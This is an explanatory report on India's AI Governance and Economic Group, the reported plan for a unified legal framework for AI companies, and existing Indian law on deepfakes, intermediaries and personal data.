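# India's AI Governance and Economic Group and the plan for one legal framework for AI companies

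## What India's AI governance group was reported to be planning

On 29 April 2026, the Indian news site Rediff published Aashish Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. Aryan (2026) wrote that senior officials expected a new body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), to push for one legal framework for companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI). India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, had set up AIGEG earlier that month to coordinate AI policy across the central government. Both the group and the report date from April 2026, though some accounts say September.

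India has no Act of Parliament devoted to AI. According to a lawyers' guide, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Indian law covers AI mainly by extending established legal principles. "Unified legal framework" here means a single set of binding rules for AI companies in every sector. Such a framework would therefore be a considerable change, whatever legal form it took.

The officials who spoke to Aryan expected the framework to cover developers of chatbot systems and of both small and large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. If the mention of small models came from the officials and not from the reporter, they were not thinking of a law for only the most powerful systems. They also expected broader rules on how the technology itself should function. A rule for companies might settle who is responsible for a harmful product,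 while a rule on functioning might forbid a chatbot to produce certain kinds of output.

The framework would apply to every company that operates in India or offers AI tools and services there. On that wording, it would cover a foreign developer with Indian users as well as a start-up in Bengaluru. One official also spoke of clearer boundaries for AI products and of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of a product under relaxed or special rules. Officials also had non-regulatory plans for AIGEG, covering funding and worker retraining.

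### How much weight the report can bear

Aryan's report has weaker sourcing for its more detailed claims. It attributes the expectation that AIGEG will push for a framework to senior officials, but the details about boundaries and sandboxes to only one official "familiar with the discussions". The sentence that applies the framework to all companies in India is not separately attributed. Aryan names none of these people and cites no AIGEG decision or draft text.

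The one official whom Aryan quotes directly is also less specific than the headline. "Companies developing and offering AI tools must be held accountable", the official said, and must comply with domestic laws, which they would have to do even without new legislation. The official's remark that AI raises different challenges from those of internet companies, for which rules already exist, is a better hint that new rules were coming. The passage on sandboxes confuses a space for testing products with a limit that products "must not overstep", a mistake that an official working from a draft would probably not have made.

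The story is also older than its date on Rediff. On 21 April, Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026), a digest for candidates in India's civil service examinations, summarised an article with almost the same headline and the same content. EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* credits the story to the financial daily Business Standard, citing unnamed officials. Rediff very likely republished the story, so these accounts amount to one piece of reporting and do not confirm each other.

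The earlier date means the officials spoke when AIGEG was at most eight days old, since the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) dates its creation to 13 April. MeitY had announced the group's advisory body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), on 18 April. A group that new is unlikely to have worked out a position on the law. The officials were more likely describing what they wanted AIGEG to do, or what they assumed it would do.

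Other outlets made the claim stronger when they repeated it. Aryan wrote that officials expected AIGEG to "push for" a framework. Vision IAS wrote in its summary that the government had established AIGEG to develop one, and EnterpriseAM's headline said that India was drawing it up. Neither outlet added a new source. A reader who saw only the later versions could easily believe that a draft existed in April.

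Contrary evidence from the same week also comes from an unnamed source, a MeitY official quoted in a news article that the compliance firm Infinity Compliance reposted as *‘Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation’*. "Their role is only to advise the government", the official said of the two new bodies, adding that they had no statutory authority and that their recommendations would not be binding. The official also said the government considered a dedicated AI law unnecessary for now but had not ruled one out.

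Both accounts can be true. An advisory group may push for something that the government does not yet think it needs, and a "legal framework" does not have to be a new Act. Officials within one ministry may also have disagreed. But both accounts rely on unnamed sources, so neither is enough to discount the other, and the April report cannot be treated as a statement of government policy.

The group's published mandate gives the report some indirect support. According to the brokerage Angel One's *Centre Sets Up AI Governance and Economic Group for National AI Strategy*, AIGEG's tasks include identifying regulatory gaps and assessing whether laws need amendment. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* calls it the central mechanism for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. A group with that mandate could well recommend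 common rules for AI companies, but it could equally conclude that a few amendments are enough.

Later events fit the report's general direction better than its details. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that by 23 October the IT minister was publicly arguing that AI's risks now warranted a law. The officials were therefore right in April that pressure for binding rules would grow, but the minister's change of view does not establish whether AIGEG was the source of that pressure.

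Forecasts of timing deserve more suspicion. In a 23 June article about a risk framework and a new law for AI companies, the Hindi edition of Business Standard reported that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year (अंशु, 2026). In early December, MeitY had not yet published even the consultation paper that was supposed to open the public debate.

The April report is good enough evidence that some senior officials wanted or foresaw common rules for AI companies. It is weaker evidence of what those rules would contain, because so much of the detail comes from one person.

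### The ministry and its main officials

Statements by named officials carry more weight, and on AI policy most of them come from two people at MeitY. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Union (central government) minister for electronics and information technology, chairs AIGEG. S. Krishnan is the ministry's secretary, the civil servant who runs it, and whoever holds that post also heads TPEC. IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026) still named Krishnan as secretary on 24 September 2026.

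Vaishnaw can announce what the government intends to propose, while Krishnan can report what the ministry is working on and has been careful about the limits of his authority. On 3 July, journalists asked Krishnan when new AI regulation would appear. He said that officials could prepare draft legislation but that he could not comment on when it would finally come out, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). His answer is a reason to be cautious about dates offered by unnamed officials.

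Jitin Prasada, the minister of state (a junior minister) at MeitY, answers questions from members of Parliament about how existing law applies to AI. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), an opinion column by a privacy specialist, describes one such answer from the summer of 2026. Prasada told Parliament that India's main law on computers and online services applies whatever technology a service uses, including AI. Such answers put the government's reading of the law on record, though a court may read it differently.

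### What binds a company in India

Whether a company could be punished for ignoring the "framework" depends on the legal rank of the instrument used, which is not clear from that word. Indian authorities have already applied instruments of four ranks to AI or to services that carry it.

An Act of Parliament ranks highest and can create offences and penalties. Both Houses must pass it and the President must assent to it. The most relevant Act here is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Section 69A lets the government order an intermediary (a service that stores or passes on other people's content, such as a social network) to block content. Refusal carries a fine and up to seven years in prison.

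Rules made under the Act rank below it and can go no further than it allows. Parliament delegates the power to fill in details, the ministry drafts the rules, and they take effect when the government publishes them in the official gazette, without a vote on a new bill. The leading example is MeitY's 2021 rules for intermediaries (the IT Rules), which the government amended in February 2026 to deal with deepfakes and other realistic content made or altered by computer. The Pioneer reported that platforms such as X and Instagram must now remove such content within three hours once a court or a competent authority flags it.

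A platform that breaks the IT Rules can lose its "safe harbour" under Section 79 of the IT Act, which protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post as long as they meet certain conditions. The platform can then face claims or prosecution over its users' content. This is a serious threat to a social network, but the effect on a chatbot maker is less clear because a chatbot produces its own text. Prasada told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the service and its functions.

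A ministry can also issue an advisory, a letter telling companies what it expects of them. This involves no parliamentary process, and the ministry can change its mind in days. In March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory covering AI models, large language models and software using generative AI, including algorithms still in testing, according to NatStrat's *Why India urgently needs a legal framework to regulate artificial intelligence*. Law.asia's *Call for focused approach to AI regulation in India* recounts that the advisory required companies to get approval before deploying AI models. MeitY replaced it that same month with a version that dropped the approval requirement. According to Chambers, the new version still demanded that companies label the possible unreliability of a model's output before offering the model to users in India.

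A company that ignores an advisory faces legal consequences only if it also breaks the Act or the rules behind it. MeitY's March 2026 proposal to change the IT Rules supports this reading. The changes would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's directives, advisories and guidelines on carrying out those rules, Inc42's *Centre Sets Up AI Governance Body To Align Policy Across Ministries* reported. MeitY would have little reason to propose this duty if advisories were already binding on their own.

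Voluntary guidelines are the weakest of these instruments. MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines) on 5 November 2025. The government's information bureau, PIB, describes them as a principle-based approach built on seven "sutras", or guiding maxims. No company can be fined or prosecuted for departing from them. Some of their advice is for government bodies rather than companies. For example, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) notes that the Guidelines advise a committee of another government department on the use of copyrighted works to train AI, recommending a balanced approach that would allow text and data mining while protecting rights holders.

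The officials' talk of holding companies accountable suggests an Act or rules under one. Another advisory or a second set of guidelines could contain the same expectations but would not make them enforceable.

### From an expectation to a law

On 6 December 2026, no unified legal framework was in force, and AI companies in India remained subject to existing law. On 8 October, Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper was delayed, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

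To get from the expectation of April to binding rules, the government has to complete several pieces of work:

1. It needs a body that can bring the ministries to a common position. AIGEG is meant to be that body, but it can only advise, so its usefulness depends on who sits on it and whether ministers listen.
2. Somebody has to establish what existing law fails to cover. If the IT Act already reaches AI services, as Prasada told Parliament, the case for new law has to rest on particular harms or particular companies that it misses.
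3. The government must choose the instrument. Rules under the IT Act would be quicker to make than a new Act, but they could not reach beyond the powers that Parliament granted in 2000 and in later amendments.
4. The text must define which companies it covers and who pays when something goes wrong. The company that builds a model (the developer) is often not the one that puts it to use (the deployer). If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the law has to say which of them answers for it.
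5. The limits have to be precise enough to test a product against, and some authority must have the power to run the tests and act on the results. The sandboxes that the official mentioned in April belong here.
6. Then come public consultation and the formal passage into law. For an Act that means a bill, votes in both Houses, the President's assent and a date on which its provisions start to apply.

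The order is logical, though MeitY has not strictly followed it. On 9 July Krishnan announced that the ministry would begin both stakeholder discussions and the drafting of AI regulation. In August, Nadkarni observed that the regulation's form, scope and relation to existing law were all still undecided.

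## Who sits on AIGEG and what it can decide

MeitY created AIGEG with an office memorandum, a written instruction that Indian ministries use for their own administrative business. The memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), is dated 13 April 2026. A deputy secretary signed it and the minister approved it. It lists the group's ten members, by office, and its nine tasks.

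The government announced the group in an official statement three days later, on Thursday, 16 April, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, a PTI story. The press release, reprinted in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, links to the order. Nadkarni wrote that MeitY announced the group on 13 April, but that is the date of the order, as Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy* also reported. TPEC's order has the same date.

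### Two proposals in one body

The official statement traced AIGEG to recommendations in two government documents, the Guidelines and the Economic Survey. The two had asked for different bodies.

A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, drafted MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). It observed that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies and that AI fell under the jurisdiction of many existing authorities. The committee therefore recommended a small, permanent, "decision-making" AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and an expert committee to advise it. It also recommended more resources for the recently established AI Safety Institute, which would give both bodies technical support.

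The other source is *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey 2025-26, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. The ministry's economists worried most about jobs, arguing that unchecked automation would be destabilising in a country with so many workers. They proposed an AI Economic Council, separate from the governance group, and said one of the council's most urgent duties would be to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption".

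The economists' own evidence for the worry is modest. They fitted a statistical model to US employment in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, as generative AI tools spread, employment in those services responded less to economic growth than before, while the rest of the private sector showed no such lasting change. The economists called this a structural shift but declined to say that AI had caused it. They were right to be cautious, because the model only compares the months before and after a date, and white-collar firms may have had other reasons to hire differently after the pandemic. The data are also American and end in mid-2025, so AIGEG would have to study Indian employment itself.

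MeitY merged the two proposals. Five of AIGEG's nine tasks repeat, almost word for word, the functions that Ravindran's committee suggested for the governance group. A sixth, developing India's position and strategy on AI governance, comes from the same passage. The other three, on a ten-year roadmap, sorting AI uses and the labour market, come from the Economic Survey. MeitY seems to have merged them quickly. Its *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) still instructs the experts to assist the "AI Governance Group", a body that does not exist under that name.

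The merger also combined two views of how fast AI should spread. "Innovation over Restraint", one of the seven maxims in the Guidelines, puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The Economic Council's corresponding principle was "Sequencing over Speed", which delays adoption until institutions and skills are ready. AIGEG must now settle internally a disagreement that two separate bodies could have argued before ministers, and its order contains no rule on which view prevails.

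AIGEG's tasks leave out two of the council's stricter principles. The economists wanted every major AI deployment to show a credible path to net social and economic benefit, and they wanted strict rules on worker monitoring and the misuse of surveillance.

### The members

Ravindran's committee had offered its list of members as an illustration, and MeitY departed from it considerably.

| Office | Governance group as proposed | AIGEG as created |
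|---|---|---|
| Minister for electronics and IT | No seat | Chair |
| Minister of state for electronics and IT | No seat | Vice-chair |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Chair | Member |
| MeitY | Member | Secretary, as convener |
| Department of Telecommunications | Member | Secretary |
| Department of Science and Technology | Member | Secretary |
| NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | Member | Chief executive |
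| Chief Economic Adviser | No seat | Member |
| Department of Economic Affairs | No seat | Secretary |
| National Security Council Secretariat | No seat | Representative |
| Ministries of Home Affairs and External Affairs | Members | No seat |
| Telecom Regulatory Authority, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board | Members | No seat |
| Sector bodies, among them the central bank (Reserve Bank of India, RBI) and the markets regulator (Securities and Exchange Board of India, SEBI) | Members | No seat |

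The most important change is that the IT minister, Vaishnaw, chairs the group rather than a scientific adviser. An adviser can recommend a rule, but Vaishnaw runs the ministry that drafts the IT Rules and would probably sponsor any bill, so AIGEG's proposals are more likely to be adopted. The group is also less independent of MeitY, which now supplies the chair, the vice-chair and the convener. Vaishnaw also holds the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios, so the group has to compete for his time.

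The Chief Economic Adviser, whose office prepares the Economic Survey, and the secretary of economic affairs both have seats on AIGEG. The labour ministry has none, although a third of the group's mandate concerns jobs wholly or in part. The health, agriculture and education ministries have none either, although officials hoped to concentrate money in those fields. AIGEG can presumably consult all four ministries, but their officials have no right to attend when it decides which jobs or projects come first.

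TPEC has six members. The MeitY secretary chairs it, and two members are academics, Ravindran and IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona. The other three represent industry bodies: NASSCOM (software and service companies), the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT (IT manufacturers). Companies that a new law would regulate are therefore well represented among the experts advising on it.

Ravindran's committee had wanted TPEC to have a wider range of expertise, including law and public policy, public administration, national security and law enforcement. The order does not reserve a seat for a lawyer or a police specialist, though an industry association could send a lawyer. The AI Safety Institute has no seat on AIGEG or TPEC.

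News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported MeitY's explanation that AIGEG sets direction and coordinates policy, while TPEC turns technical and policy questions into usable advice. TPEC is to brief AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* calls TPEC a "standing" body, so MeitY intended it to continue beyond a single report. The MeitY secretary chairs TPEC and also convenes AIGEG, which should make communication easy but gives the secretary a good deal of influence over which advice reaches AIGEG.

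### The tasks, one by one

AIGEG's first task under the order is to coordinate AI policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators (authorities for a single industry), and to oversee questions that cross sectors. For example, if a bank's chatbot advises customers on loans, the RBI supervises the bank, MeitY administers the law on online services, and the Data Protection Board deals with breaches of the data protection law. If each wanted a different warning on the customer's screen, AIGEG would be the natural place to agree on one, but the order has no procedure for settling the matter if they still disagreed.

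AIGEG's tasks also include overseeing national AI governance initiatives and promoting responsible innovation in key sectors. These two tasks are broad enough to cover almost anything the government does with AI, and they make one group responsible for both promotion and oversight.

Studying emerging risks and regulatory gaps is the AIGEG task closest to the unified legal framework reported in April. The order's phrase "need for legal amendments" suggests changes to existing Acts more than a new one. That was also the preference in the Guidelines.

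AIGEG can also "issue guidelines" to hold firms accountable for complying with local laws. The one official Aryan quoted directly in April used nearly the same words, so the official may have been paraphrasing a mandate MeitY had already published rather than describing a new plan. That possibility does not explain what Aryan reported about sandboxes and language models, which the order does not mention.

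AIGEG is tasked with developing India's position and strategy on AI governance, and Tech Observer reported that MeitY wanted it to prepare the country's position for international forums. The Ministry of External Affairs, which Ravindran's committee expected to handle AI diplomacy, is not a member, so the group will have to consult it separately.

For the ten-year roadmap, AIGEG has to work with industry and others to estimate which kinds of jobs AI will affect, where the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will replace workers or assist them. According to the Economic Survey, the purpose was to let the government adjust schools and training before the jobs changed. A forecast that far ahead will contain large errors, and the Survey's economists expected governance to require continuous monitoring and correction. The order sets no date for the roadmap's first version and no schedule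 for revising it.

The labour assessment is meant to come before adoption, with plans for workers who have to move. Those plans must account for informal employment, skill differences and regional differences. MeitY took this list from the Economic Survey but left out its last item, "limited safety nets". The omission could be just for brevity, but it is unfortunate because workers without savings or unemployment insurance cannot wait long for a transition plan to work.

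### Deploy, pilot or defer

AIGEG must classify AI uses as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer", based on whether the country has the data, skills and legal frameworks for them and whether its labour market can adjust. According to Tech Observer, "deploy" means a use is ready for adoption, "pilot" means it needs limited testing, and "defer" means the law, data or skills are not yet adequate.

Suppose that a state school board wants AI to mark the handwritten exam papers of a million pupils. The case is invented, but it is the sort of thing AIGEG might have to classify:

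- **Data:** The board has ten years of marked papers in Hindi and English, but only a few hundred in Santali, a smaller language.
- **Skills:** Its examiners know the marking scheme well, but none of them has ever checked marks given by software.
- **Law:** A pupil may ask for a second examiner. The board's rules do not say whether software may give the first mark.
- **Labour:** Marking is seasonal work for teachers, who would lose a fee and keep their jobs.

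For Hindi and English, the data and the labour market are ready, the skills are not, and the law is unclear. If AIGEG goes by the weakest of these four factors, it would choose "defer". If it weighs them together, a pilot in one district looks reasonable, provided teachers still mark every paper and only their marks count. The unclear law would then not harm pupils, and examiners would get the practice they need. Santali has to wait for more data either way. The same product would therefore have two labels, and AIGEG would have to decide how narrowly to define a "use" before it could publish any list.

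If the markers were instead full-time employees in a town with little other office work, the decision could change from "pilot" to "defer" on labour grounds, even though the software would be just as good. A product-safety regulator would not normally consider the effect on jobs.

The four grounds also omit the system's accuracy and the harm it could do, so these can be considered only through the legal ground. A harmless tool could be placed under "defer" because it threatens many jobs, and a risky one under "deploy" because the data and skills exist. The sorting thus helps with planning adoption, but a law on AI companies would still need its own way to classify risk.

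Under the order, a label has no consequences. The Economic Survey had suggested that the council "may be empowered" to classify uses, but MeitY gave AIGEG the task without the power to stop anyone. The school board could still go ahead with a system labelled "defer" unless another rule prevented it.

The labels might have some force if government funding depended on them. In a separate proposal on data, the Economic Survey called access the state's most effective lever and suggested making access to government datasets, national AI programmes and public contracts conditional on compliance. If ministries refused to fund uses marked "defer", many public bodies would take the label seriously, but a private company that needed no government money or data could ignore it.

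### Funding and retraining

The unnamed officials who spoke to Aryan in April expected AIGEG to direct most funding to a limited number of uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, or between late April and late October 2027 counting from the report. The order gives AIGEG neither a budget nor the task of allocating one. The plan fits AIGEG's general duty to promote AI in key sectors, but other parts of government would have to supply the money.

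A deadline of 12 to 18 months favours projects that already exist. The Economic Survey mentions AI-enabled farming networks that have improved market access, price discovery and logistics for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states. It also describes a project in 18 classrooms across three schools in the city of Pimpri-Chinchwad. The farming networks could plausibly report prices or sales within about a year. The school project has reported more engaged pupils and more focused teachers, but it is harder to tell whether the pupils learn more, and 18 classrooms are too few to justify a national programme. If AIGEG chooses uses of AI by how soon they can produce measurable results, it may pass over slower projects that would have done more good.

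The same officials said that reskilling would be a priority and that AIGEG planned consultations to identify the jobs at risk. These claims have better support than the one about funding, because the published mandate includes transition plans and an assessment of job profiles. But the order contains no retraining scheme, target or funding.

AIGEG could borrow ideas from the Economic Survey, which proposes an "Earn-and-Learn" scheme for pupils from class 11 onwards (the last two years of school). They would combine study with paid placements that count towards a qualification. The Survey also recommends mapping skilled occupations with staff shortages, such as nursing and elderly care, and expanding the training for them. These proposals would mostly help people at the start of their careers. A 45-year-old call-centre worker needs different help, and neither document includes a specific programme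 for such workers.

### Whether AIGEG can bind anyone

AIGEG cannot bind a company. The order cites no Act as the basis of the group's authority and gives it no power to fine companies, inspect them or demand information. The order is an office memorandum, which can organise the government's own work but cannot create an offence. This confirms what an unnamed MeitY official said in April, that the new bodies had no statutory authority.

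The statement of 16 April called AIGEG the "apex inter-ministerial body". This phrase describes the group's rank within government and does not imply that it has power over anyone outside government.

AIGEG's task of issuing guidelines to firms changes little, because its guidelines have no more force than a MeitY advisory. If MeitY adopts its March proposal on the IT Rules, it could reissue under its own name an AIGEG guideline on carrying out those rules, and social networks would have to follow it. Chatbot makers would have to follow it only if they counted as intermediaries.

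The group's influence depends on powers its members already hold. If the ten members agree that chatbots need a new disclosure rule, Vaishnaw can have MeitY draft one, and the telecommunications secretary can raise the matter in a department that deals with phone companies. None of them needs AIGEG's permission to act, but agreeing beforehand makes one department less likely to undo another's work. AIGEG can recommend a bill for the unified legal framework and help remove objections to it, but the bill would still have to go through the ordinary lawmaking process.

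Similarly, the order lets AIGEG "coordinate policy" across regulators but does not allow it to give them instructions. If the RBI prefers its own rules for AI in banking, AIGEG can only try to persuade it.

### The missing regulators

Nadkarni called the exclusion of the sectoral regulators a "notable gap" and reported public discussion of it. The regulators listed in the column were the telecom, competition and data protection authorities, the RBI and SEBI. Ravindran's committee had wanted all of them as members.

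According to IndiaAI, the website of the government's AI programme, AIGEG keeps policy and oversight aligned across sectors while individual regulators retain their "domain-specific roles". This addresses the fear that AIGEG will take over the regulators' work, but not the critics' complaint that the people who will have to enforce AI policy have no part in making it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the regulators out. Including all the proposed ones would have given the "small" group well over ten members. Serving under a minister as chair could also expose independent regulators to political pressure. The financial and telecom regulators are indirectly represented, since the secretaries for economic affairs and telecommunications know their work, but competition policy has no obvious representative.

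The critics still have the better argument about a unified legal framework. Under the Guidelines, sectoral regulators lead in monitoring harm, giving guidance and enforcing the rules. If a lender's AI system wrongly refuses loans, the RBI is more likely to learn of it than the officials on AIGEG. A group that drafts common rules without this knowledge may create duties that conflict with existing ones or that nobody can check. Excluding the RBI is particularly odd because Ravindran's committee adapted its seven maxims from a report that an RBI committee published in August 2025.

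The order neither gives the regulators a standing invitation nor requires the group to consult them before recommending a law. Either provision would answer most of the objection without enlarging the group.

### No public trace of its work

As of 6 December 2026, there was no readily traceable public record of an AIGEG meeting, roadmap or labour assessment, or of any use being sorted into the three categories. The official notices about TPEC describe its duties but do not establish whether it has met. This does not prove that either body is idle, because the orders do not require them to publish minutes or advice. The orders also set no timetable for meetings.

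The ministry has taken all the visible steps towards a law, such as Krishnan's announcement in July and Vaishnaw's promise of a consultation paper. Both men also hold leading posts in AIGEG, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group shaped any of these steps.

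## Finding what existing Indian law does not cover

A gap review tests whether a new law would add anything to existing law. The reviewer lists the harms that people worry about and finds any law that already applies to each. The reviewer then asks whom a victim could hold responsible and what the victim could get, such as the removal of a post, compensation or a prosecution. Any harm for which these questions remain unanswered goes on a list of gaps.

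Suppose fraudsters clone a shopkeeper's voice and phone his regular customers to ask for a loan. Cheating is a crime whatever tool is used, so the fraudsters can be held responsible if the police find them, but the company that sold the cloning software may not be liable. The reviewer would record this, but legal research cannot settle the political question of whether it is a fault in the law or a reasonable limit on a toolmaker's liability.

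Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), a note for civil service candidates, cites an Indian Express report of 22 July 2026 that the cyber laws division of MeitY had the job of analysing gaps in the IT Act. This account is second-hand, and any findings may have to wait for the delayed consultation paper. Speaking on the record on 3 July, Krishnan said that existing provisions had so far been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that more law might be necessary. The Pioneer's report of his remarks includes no example from him of a harm that the law misses.

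A review of the IT Act alone would be too narrow. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, also lists copyright, data protection, consumer and criminal statutes as applying to AI. The financial regulators have their own rules as well.

### Realistic fakes and the 2026 IT Rules

India's closest equivalent to an AI law is the set of amendments to the IT Rules that MeitY notified on 10 February 2026 and that took effect ten days later. CMS calls them India's first binding AI-specific obligations. They deal with "synthetically generated information". JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that this means sound, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that it seems authentic. The content must also show a person or event in a way that people would probably take for real. A cartoon of a minister would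 not qualify, because people would not mistake it for the minister.

The amendments exclude routine editing, such as colour correction and compression, and changes that only improve accessibility or translation. They also exclude drafts, teaching materials and illustrations made in good faith, unless the result is a false document.

The definition is limited to sound and pictures, so it mostly excludes text. JSA concludes that a chatbot's written answers, summaries and code may not count unless they amount to a false document or a false electronic record. The October 2025 draft had no such limit, and industry bodies including NASSCOM complained during the consultation that it was too broad. The omission of text therefore looks deliberate, and a reviewer should not record it as an oversight.

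The amendments bind only intermediaries, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot maker is one. If an intermediary's tools let people create or spread synthetically generated information, its main duties are to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content, and to label synthetic content that is lawful. Unlawful content includes sexual images of people who did not consent, false documents, material on obtaining explosives or arms, and deceptive portrayals of real people or events.

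Suppose a user asks a video app to generate a clip of a state minister taking a bribe. If the app's owner is an intermediary, its technical measures should block the request. If the user instead asks for a fictional newsreader reading a recipe, the app may produce the clip, but it must add a prominent label and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that includes an identifier for the system that made the clip. The owner must not let anyone remove the label or the metadata.

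The user then uploads the clip to a large social network, one with more than five million registered users in India. The network has to ask the user whether the clip is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the clip before publishing it. If the network knowingly publishes an unlabelled fake, it has failed in its duty of care and can lose its safe harbour.

This arrangement works best when every company in the chain cooperates. When someone makes a clip with a freely downloadable video model on a home computer, no intermediary is involved, so the clip may reach the network without a label or metadata. The network must then rely on the uploader's honesty and its own detection software. Smaller networks do not have to ask the uploader. The size of the label is also uncertain, since MeitY dropped the draft's requirement that it cover at least 10% of the picture or playing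 time and asked only that it be easy to notice.

The amendments also cut the deadline for removing content after a court order or an official notice from 36 hours to three. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* gives a two-hour limit for complaints about nudity, impersonation or morphed images. JSA describes the two-hour limit as applying to police requests, but AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) also ties it to deepfakes and intimate images, so Vikaspedia's reading is probably right. That reading is also more useful for victims, because they can trigger the deadline themselves without a judge or an official.

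### The draft of March 2026

MeitY published a draft of a second set of amendments on 30 March 2026, revised it on 21 April and took comments until 7 May. AZB & Partners still listed it as a draft on 1 July. Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), published three weeks later, lists continuous labelling of AI content as a measure already taken. This is most likely a mistake, since continuous labelling is one of the draft's proposals.

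The draft would require a label to stay visible for the whole length of a video. This would close a small gap, because a viewer who joins late or sees an extract misses a label shown only for the first two seconds.

The same draft would also oblige intermediaries to follow MeitY's advisories and guidelines or risk their safe harbour. Each one would have to be in writing and state its legal basis and the class of intermediaries it covers. MeitY could then fill gaps by letter, within weeks, as new kinds of harm appeared. Digital rights groups have good reason to object, because Parliament would not see the letters before they took effect, and a platform would have to risk its safe harbour to challenge one.

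Press groups have more to fear from another part of the draft, which has little to do with AI. A government oversight system that can block or modify content now applies to publishers of news and of online films and series. The draft would extend it to intermediaries and to news and current affairs posted by ordinary users. A resident who films a collapsed bridge and posts the video with a comment on the contractor could come under the same system as a newspaper. An inter-departmental committee would hear cases that MeitY refers to it and send its recommendations back to MeitY. The objection is that officials would be judging reports about the government, and that platforms would delete such posts to be safe.

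The government can reply that false news does as much damage from a private account as from a newspaper, but it lost a similar argument in September 2024. The Bombay High Court then struck down a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government unit identify false news about the central government's business. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others had challenged the amendment. If MeitY wants continuous labels soon, it would do better to separate them from the provisions on news.

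### Deepfakes in the courts

India has no statute on deepfakes or on a person's right to control the use of their face and voice. Courts have protected people under the law of privacy, reputation and "personality rights" (a person's control over commercial and other uses of their identity). According to Chambers, a famous actor won such protection in 2023 against unauthorised use of their identity by AI.

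Such orders were frequent in the summer of 2026. Nadkarni reported that on 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house of Parliament, complained about many deepfakes and morphed images. On 5 August the Bombay High Court told social media platforms to take down AI-generated material that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over a programme to blend ethanol into fuel.

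These two were politicians with lawyers. A case before the Madurai bench of the Madras High Court on 2 July better shows what the law does for everyone else. It concerned morphed images of an Indian woman living in Singapore, which somebody had circulated without her consent. The judges directed the Tamil Nadu police to investigate promptly. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) reports that the judges considered such images an attack on bodily privacy and on the constitutional right to life. They added that the police must do more than register a case, and should preserve the digital evidence at once and get the images removed.

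Together, the orders suggest that the gap for deepfakes is mainly in enforcement. A victim can sue and ask the police to act, and since February platforms have had to deal with complaints within hours. Yet according to Nadkarni, the Bombay judges were still asking in August why platforms had no effective process for plainly abusive material, so that victims had to go to court. A day later, the government said that it had strengthened the rules and shortened the deadlines, IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported. The judges and the government could both be right, because a two-hour deadline does little for a victim if nobody checks whether platforms meet it.

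Court orders are also a slow way to stop copying. An order against five named posts may not cover a copy posted the next morning, so the victim may have to go back to the judge with a new list.

### Personal data that people have made public

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) contains general rules on personal data that also apply to AI companies. CMS summarises the main duties as informed consent, security safeguards and notice of breaches. Organisations that the government classes as "significant data fiduciaries" must also audit their algorithms and assess the effect of their processing on people's data.

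Most of this does not apply yet, because the Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni. Until then, CMS explains, a person who suffers loss from certain breaches of the IT Act can go to an adjudicating officer appointed by the central government under that Act. India does not yet have a fully operational specialised privacy regulator.

The Act's most important provision for AI is its exemption for data that individuals have voluntarily made public. Vision IAS notes that this makes scraping (the automated copying of web pages) hard to control. Because Section 3 places such data outside the Act altogether, people lose the right to have it corrected or erased as well as the right to refuse consent.

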